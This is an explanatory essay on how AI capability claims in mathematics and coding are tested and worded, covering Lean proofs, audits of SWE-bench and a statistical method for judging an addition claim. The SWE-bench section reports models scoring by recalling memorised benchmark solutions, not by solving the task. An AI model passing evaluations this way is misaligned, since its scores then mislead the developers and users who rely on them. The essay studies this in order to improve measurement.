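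Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project since 2024 to translate the proof into Lean. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see whether Claude could make some progress, and Claude finished the whole proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

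Unlike the Jacobian map, this result was already known. Claude could have learned from Wiles's argument and decades of commentary on it, and mathematicians had been developing methods for encoding it. But there was no complete Lean proof to copy.

It is striking that such a long proof is correct when models of early 2025 went wrong within 50 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but those models had no checker. Suppose that a model proves each intermediate theorem correctly only half the time. It would have almost no chance of getting 29,500 right in a row on its own, but if a checker rejects each faulty proof, the model needs about two attempts per theorem, or 59,000 in total, and the finished proof contains no errors. A Lean proof is excellent evidence about a theorem and about the combined system of model and checker, but much weaker evidence of how often the model makes mistakes.

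### What a new theorem leaves unmeasured

Solving a problem once doesn't show how reliably a model can solve it. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and its developer runs it 300 times and checks every result, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The theorem would be just as true as if the model had succeeded every time, but someone who wants to trust a single unchecked answer needs to know the success rate per attempt. The number of problems tried matters too, because a developer that announces ten solved problems may have tried twelve or a thousand.

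People also contribute to these results in ways that are hard to measure. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg reports that since about the end of July 2026 a single prompt has been enough to solve some difficult problems, including some that Goldberg had tried without success. A typical prompt names the problem, suggests earlier results to build on, and tells the model to persist, check its work and produce a Lean proof. Choosing those earlier results may take an expert. Goldberg adds that this doesn't work on every problem, and that an important factor is the models' training on all past mathematics, which no human could absorb. This training gives models an advantage in knowing methods, but applying known methods to an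 unsolved problem is still transfer.

Gowers reasoned in August that models were not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have led to many more results. He also noticed that nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved, including the Jacobian conjecture, were solved by finding counterexamples. He pointed out that models can also prove difficult statements, and he was wary of building a theory on this pattern, partly because it is hard to define what counts as a counterexample. He expected his remarks to become outdated quickly.

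Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. The blogger dynomight, in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), estimates that AI raises productivity by about 50%, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. With that gain, the same work takes two-thirds of the time, so any steps that AI made instantaneous can have taken up only about a third of the original time. The rest of the work includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising an argument until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some of it.

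### Solving as a proxy for understanding

In a declaration that Tao published in September 2026, 25 Fields medallists object to using famous problems as a benchmark. They call solving a problem "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights. Mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the proof until it could go into a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The medallists warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

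The medallists are worried about human understanding and take no position on whether the models understand anything, but their argument also applies to testing. A solved problem was a good measure of insight because a person could hardly solve it without gaining some. We cannot assume the same of a model. With the Jacobian map, the answer came first, and Tao and others then had to work out why it was true.

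Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical reason to want explanations as well as answers. People who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to ask.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He did not get far, but he later understood the mathematics of such differences much better for having discovered it himself. He objects to the letter because mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong.

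In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and that the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one of them can absorb. The comparison is limited, because people wrote those pages and understood their own parts, whereas a model's proof may contain parts that nobody has understood. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan finds it strange that institutions that have rewarded mathematicians for output should blame machines for producing it efficiently.

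### How SWE-bench marks a repair

For programming, the best-known test has been SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. Each of its problems comes from a bug report or request that programmers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

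In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three per problem, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers reported scores on it with nearly every major release. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

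The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that could be passed only by fixing the bug in one particular way. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the bug report. One bug report describes a single fault in a function for finding roots, but the tests cover three.

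The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, partly because each came from a change that a project's maintainers had accepted. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it audited only problems that were hard for its model. About 82 of those 138 problems were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

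If nobody could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But models passed some of them for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the report did not explicitly specify. In its reasoning trace, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. An excellent programmer who had never seen that version would have failed this problem.

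OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every problem to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the report for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the repair when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

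OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation too. The best score on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automated process aided by AI agents found 200 broken problems and human engineers found 249. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of these, perhaps by guessing what the hidden tests required or because the tests were too lenient. The engineers judged that the tests for 9.4% of all the problems checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

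### Would the maintainers accept it?

A change can pass every test and still be rejected by the people who maintain the software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 changes written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, a figure adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions.

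If half of the passing changes are unacceptable, a score of 60% means that maintainers would accept only about 30% of a model's repairs without revision. METR does not regard this as a fundamental limit on ability. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainers and revises the work. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure does not measure those in use at the end of 2026.

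These studies show that a test-based score can be too low or too high. Overly strict tests reject correct repairs, and maintainers may not want to keep code even if it passes every test.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Even well-written tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs by running open-source software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but it can never try every possible input. A proof can cover them all, but such proofs have historically taken experts years, so few projects had them.

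Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz. The proofs concern the compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site OpenNET, an automatic process turned the existing OSS-Fuzz tests into mathematical statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, which a proof checker called Rocq can verify. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed, including one in libexpat that allowed certain inputs to overflow a block of memory.

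The guarantee is precise but narrow. It covers 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, and assumes a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A program can be proved never to crash and still be wrong, like a function that should double numbers but always returns 6. OpenNET describes one stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published specification.

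### Which claims are settled

If "can do math" means that a system built on a language model can produce correct mathematics, the claim is true, including for some problems that experts had failed to solve. This ability also extends beyond the training data, since nobody had the Jacobian map before July 2026. It is still unclear how often a model's attempts at problems in a given field succeed without expert help, because announcements of theorems leave out the failures. It is also unclear whether models understand their proofs.

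The claim that language models can code is equally well supported if it means that they can write programs and fixes that meet a precise specification, including in large, real projects. Test-based scores do not measure how often current agents produce changes that maintainers would accept. Neither tests nor proofs show that the specification itself was right, for example that the temperature specified for the tomato grower's heater was the right one.

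## How should a capability claim be worded and tested?

Whether a language model can do mathematics depends on which system and which problems the speaker means, and how many failures the speaker will accept. A tester can settle all three before collecting results. A simple example is the claim "M can add 20-digit integers without tools", where M is an imaginary model.

### A formula for "M can do X"

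Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, complain that researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. Testing on different samples of tasks has led them to different conclusions about the same ability. Anwar and colleagues suggest, among other options, writing a capability claim as

f|_A ≈ g

which means that model f has capability g over domain A. The symbols work as follows:

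- f is the model, treated as a function that turns an input into an output.
- g is the function that gives the right output. For addition, it turns x and y into x + y.
- A is the set of inputs that the claim covers. For M, it contains every pair of whole numbers from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ − 1, the smallest and largest numbers with 20 digits.
- The bar restricts f to A, so M's performance on 30-digit numbers has no bearing on the claim.
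- The sign ≈ means that f approximates g.

The formula leaves open what counts as approximating. An answer that is wrong only in its last digit is numerically very close, but it is still a wrong sum. For addition, it makes more sense to require that f and g agree exactly on nearly all of A. M may also answer the same question differently on different occasions. We can therefore restate the claim as a probability. If a tester draws x and y at random from A, then

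P(M's answer ≠ x + y) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest failure rate that the speaker will accept. The word "can" doesn't fix ε. One wrong sum in 50 might be acceptable in a chatbot that helps with homework, but not in a bank.

A very small domain makes the formula too easy to satisfy. If A contains only 23 + 34, a model that always outputs 57 satisfies it perfectly. But there are 8.1 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a model is very unlikely to agree with g on nearly all of them by accident.

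Anwar and colleagues describe two other ways to define a capability. Under the first, a model can add if some part of its network can perform addition, even if that part is never active. This definition would suit someone who worries about what further training could bring out of a model. The second uses statistics to extract a few underlying factors from the scores of many models, as psychologists do with human test results. The domain formula fits M best because the claim is about the answers M gives.

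### Which system is the claim about?

The model f could be the bare network or a product with instructions, filters and a code interpreter. Harding and Sharadin choose the bare network, but they say that, more generally, anything held fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. When the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they think it is better to speak of a new model.

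"Without tools" rules out a calculator and running code but leaves open whether M may write out steps, which can make the task much easier. "M can add without written steps", "M can add with written steps" and "M can add by running code" are three different claims, and a tester has to choose one.

A claim that a model can do arithmetic when it can run code also needs testing. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models sums of up to 100 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, but it still made mistakes, either because it didn't use the code or because it copied the result wrongly.

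The prompt can also contribute to a model's success. A model that can add may learn to multiply from a long prompt explaining how to multiply by repeated addition. Anwar and colleagues say it is then unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. Testers don't need to settle this if they describe the prompt and attribute the result to M with that prompt.

Commercial products pose a practical problem because users may not see when the software calls another program. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also tested addition, avoided this by sending plain text requests through a connection with no tools enabled.

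### Does the test measure the ability?

A tester has to choose tasks and a success condition to stand for the ability. Researchers call this operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting test measures that ability. If Kevin's examiners had only Yuan dynasty vases, his verdicts would be evidence about his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar. Harding and Sharadin describe four aspects of construct validity.

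A test has face validity if it seems to measure the ability, as asking for sums seems to measure addition. It has convergent validity if it gives the same result as other tests of that ability. Suppose a model adds two numbers correctly when they have a plus sign between them, but not when they are the balances of two bank accounts in a short story. Then at least one of the two tests measures something besides addition.

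A test has divergent validity, also called discriminant validity, if it is sufficiently distinct from tests of other abilities. A test of 20-digit addition also requires M to read and reproduce long strings of digits. A tester can check that ability by asking M to copy 20-digit numbers. If M can't copy them, its wrong sums are weak evidence that it can't add.

A test has ecological validity if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the model, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Hardly anybody needs to add two random 20-digit numbers. A bookkeeper adds long columns of short ones, so even a perfect score on a test of 20-digit addition would be little evidence that a model can do bookkeeping.

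Benchmark designers often neglect such questions. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Nearly every article had at least one weakness.

| What the benchmark articles did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
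| Chose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same article averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. But even large errors in the last row would not change the conclusion that most articles compared models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance.

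Bean and colleagues give an example that applies to M. Contests such as AIME forbid calculators, so their problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. So a model's score on such a contest doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

### Choosing the sums

Bie and colleagues drew their numbers at random, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Random sampling lets a tester generalise from the sums tried to the rest of A, but it will probably miss some very rare kinds of sum.

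In 99,999 + 1, for example, the carry from the units column passes through all the remaining columns. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits in that column add up to 9, which happens about one time in ten. About one in 15,000 random 20-digit sums has a carry that passes through five or more columns in a row, so a sample of 200 has just over a 1% chance of including one. M could get all 200 right and still fail whenever a carry passes through that many columns.

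The solution is to test sums with long chains of carries separately. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, balanced test sums by the number of carries they required. For M, a tester could add 100 sums with long chains of carries to the 200 random ones and report the two scores side by side. A combined score would give the rare cases far too much weight for a claim about random pairs.

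The numbers must also have exactly 20 digits. Hou and colleagues found that accuracy stays nearly perfect up to a certain number of steps and then collapses, faster than it would if each step had the same independent risk of error. That number ranged from 7 to 344, depending on the model and the task, so success with ten digits is poor evidence of success with 20. Numbers with 21 digits aren't a safe substitute either, because GPT-5 processes long numbers in groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found that it added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

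### If M gets every sum right

Suppose that M answers all 200 random sums correctly. Before concluding that it can add, the tester has to rule out other explanations.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| M had memorised the answers | Draw the numbers at random from all 8.1 × 10³⁹ pairs |
| M used a calculator or ran code | Disable tools and check the record of calls |
| The marking was too generous | Accept only one final answer, and require every digit to match |
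| The tester chose the luckiest of many prompts | Choose the prompt on practice sums, then test it on new ones |

Memorisation is harder to rule out with shorter numbers. Dalton searched the public data from the later stages of the model's training and found few exact copies of the four-digit and six-digit test sums, but didn't search the earlier training text. A perturbation test, such as changing one digit of each sum, provides a further check.

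Bie and colleagues marked answers leniently. If the correct sum was 1234, they accepted "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999." This was reasonable for their purpose, since models that fail under lenient marking would also fail under strict marking. A tester who wants to show that M succeeds needs to mark strictly.

Reporting only the best of several prompts can make a model look better than it is. A model that gets 98% of sums right has a 1.8% chance of getting 200 in a row right. But if the tester tries 20 equally good prompts, with 200 new sums for each, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 30%.

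### If M gets some sums wrong

Most of the models that Bie and colleagues tested got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from the results what the models of late 2026 can do. If M also makes mistakes, the tester has to find out whether better elicitation (different prompts or more working time) would have prevented them.

Bie and colleagues told the models to write just the answer. They tried several other prompts, none of which raised accuracy significantly, and they argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on the form of the prompt. That is a fair standard for a product, because its users will phrase questions in many ways. But if a model adds reliably with one particular prompt, researchers can report that it can add with that prompt.

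More working time can also cause problems. Dalton compared answers given directly with answers given after written steps, in three successive versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. Written steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but this comparison included only sums for which the model finished both answers within 2,048 tokens. On six-digit sums, the final version often kept writing without making progress and never answered. Excluding these cases made sense for Dalton, who wanted to study how completed reasoning works, but someone who wants to know whether M can add should count them as failures, or at least report how many there were.

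A model's wrong answers can help explain why it fails. Bie and colleagues found that most were either misalignment errors or what they call close carry errors. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways, as if it were adding 5,550 and 123 instead of 555 and 123. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Together these accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. If M's errors are mostly misalignments, the tester can put spaces between the digits and see whether the errors disappear. If they do, M had trouble keeping track of the columns, not adding the digits.

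Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. Anwar and colleagues point out that a new prompt or further training can reveal an ability, but no number of unsuccessful prompts proves that a model lacks it. The claim "M can't add 20-digit integers" therefore needs a list of what the tester tried. "M did not add them reliably under these conditions" is easier to support and is often all a user needs to know.

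### What 200 correct answers establish

Let q be M's true failure rate on random 20-digit sums. If the trials are independent, the probability that M gets N sums right in a row is (1 − q)ᴺ. The tester looks for the value of q at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 200, this gives q = 0.0149. So after 200 successes in 200 independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The limit is about 14% after 20 successes in 20 trials and 0.3% after 1,000 in 1,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same formula to put an upper limit on how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, and calculates that getting this limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without an error.

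This result means that a model with a failure rate above 1.5% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that M has a 95% chance of failing less than 1.5% of the time. The tester must also fix the number of sums in advance. Someone who starts again after each mistake and reports only the successful run will eventually get a perfect score from a mediocre model.

A common formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed success rate. If p is 1, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 200 correct answers don't prove that M never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such approximations, which rest on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One alternative it describes is the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. The usual two-sided version puts the upper limit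 on M's failure rate at 1.8%, because it allows for errors in both directions. The 1.5% figure comes from the one-sided version, which is appropriate if the tester only wants an upper limit on failures.

Answers may not be independent when several questions share a prompt. Hou and colleagues asked ten questions in each prompt and found that answers to the same prompt tended to be right or wrong together. For some models, this cut the effective sample size by a factor of two to four. If M answered 200 sums in batches and the factor was two, the answers would count as only 100 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 3%. Asking each sum in a separate conversation avoids this problem.

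### Comparing M with people

Bie and colleagues remark that AI systems do worse than kindergartners at simple tasks, but they report no results for people. A tester could give the same 200 sums to adults. The adults should have pen and paper if M may write out steps, and they should have to answer at once if M does.

Suppose that adults with pen and paper get one column in 500 wrong, and therefore about 4% of 20-digit sums. A model that made 8 mistakes in 200 such sums would be doing as well, so it would be odd to say that the adults can add but the model can't. The comparison doesn't settle what ε should be, since a bank may need a lower error rate than any person could manage.

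### Predicting success on new items

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't tell a user which new problems a model will solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a team that includes the evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo, try to predict this from what each problem demands. Their method has four steps:

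1. Write descriptions of the levels of 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0 to 5 and above.
2. Have GPT-4o use these descriptions to rate every item. They rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks this way, and the ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people on a sample.
3. Run a model on the items and find the level of each demand at which it succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability on that scale.
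4. Train a separate program to predict, from an item's ratings, how likely the model is to get it right.

They tested the predictions for 15 language models. If we pick one item that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gives the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This falls to 81% for kinds of task missing from the program's training, and to 75% for whole benchmarks missing from it. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did about as well on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks (79%), and much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings are therefore most useful on new benchmarks, where users most need a prediction, although they are also least accurate there.

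These ability levels are different from reliability. A model with an ability of 4 fails half of the items at level 4, while "M can add" normally implies that M fails far less often.

For addition, Bie and colleagues have a much simpler predictor. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 20-digit sum has about four. If p is 1%, the model should get 96% of sums with four close carries right, but only 86% of sums with 15. The formula matched the errors of several models quite closely when Bie and colleagues tried it on sums with exactly 15 close carries. But the finding that accuracy collapses with length suggests that p may be higher for longer numbers, so a tester should estimate it from sums about as long as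 those in the claim.

### What changes for "M can reason"

A short program can compute g for addition, and nobody disputes its answers. Many researchers study reasoning, but they haven't agreed on such a function for it. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, classified 15,934 papers on language models and found that 3,388 directly studied reasoning. They also point out that most benchmarks can't distinguish a failure of reasoning from a failure of memory or attention.

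Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested existing benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should agree with one another more than with the rankings from knowledge benchmarks. But they often agreed with the knowledge rankings about as much as with one another. Across a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

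One of the benchmarks, which is supposed to measure social bias, includes a question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy rankings on this benchmark were more like the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than those on other tests of bias.

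Desai and colleagues show that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. Their results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because some models may be better than others at almost everything, and they acknowledge that they did not correct for this. Similarly, tests of reading and running would produce similar rankings among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, because older children do better at both. Zhou and colleagues found signs that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Scores on their knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length improved particularly on quantitative and logical reasoning.

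Zhou and colleagues suggest checking a benchmark's items directly. The items in a good reasoning benchmark should cover a wide range of reasoning demands and make few other demands. None of the 20 benchmarks they examined met both conditions. For example, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on the school problems of GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier olympiad problems in OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the harder ones. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions that require less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge. A researcher could cite the 90.5% as proof that this model can reason, or the 13.3% as proof that it can't.

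The remedy is to replace "M can reason" with narrower claims that have an answer key, such as "M can tell whether a conclusion follows from up to five premises". A theorem prover can supply the right answers, and invented words like "squirgle" and "splonky" prevent M from relying on what it knows about the subject. The tester has to make half of the arguments valid, since otherwise M could score well by always giving the more common answer. Guessing would still get half the answers right, whereas it would almost never produce a correct 20-digit sum. The tester should also present the same arguments in more than one format, because of what Desai and colleagues found. And since reasoning is a process, the tester needs evidence about M's steps as well as its answers.

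A theorem prover can't check other kinds of reasoning, such as judging how confident to be that it has rained when the street is wet. A tester can ask several experts, but they may disagree, and Bean and colleagues advise reporting this variation instead of reducing it to a single correct answer. The claim then becomes that M agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with one another. This is a claim about matching expert judgement, which may be mistaken.

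Success on both tests would support two specific claims. Someone who says simply that M can reason is also predicting success on kinds of reasoning that nobody has tested. The best way to support that prediction would be to choose new kinds of problem, state in advance how well M should do on them, and find that it does that well.

### Reporting the result

A report should name the exact version of the model, since a developer may change a product without changing its name. It should also state the conditions, the domain, the way the tester chose the items, the score and the remaining uncertainty. The results for long chains of carries and for people belong in separate sentences, because they come from different samples. If M passed the main test, the report could read:

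> M, version 1.0, gave the exact sum for all 200 pairs of 20-digit integers in the test, using no tools and up to 4,000 tokens of written steps. The pairs were drawn uniformly at random and asked in separate conversations. At 95% confidence, M's failure rate on such pairs under these conditions is at most about 1.5%.
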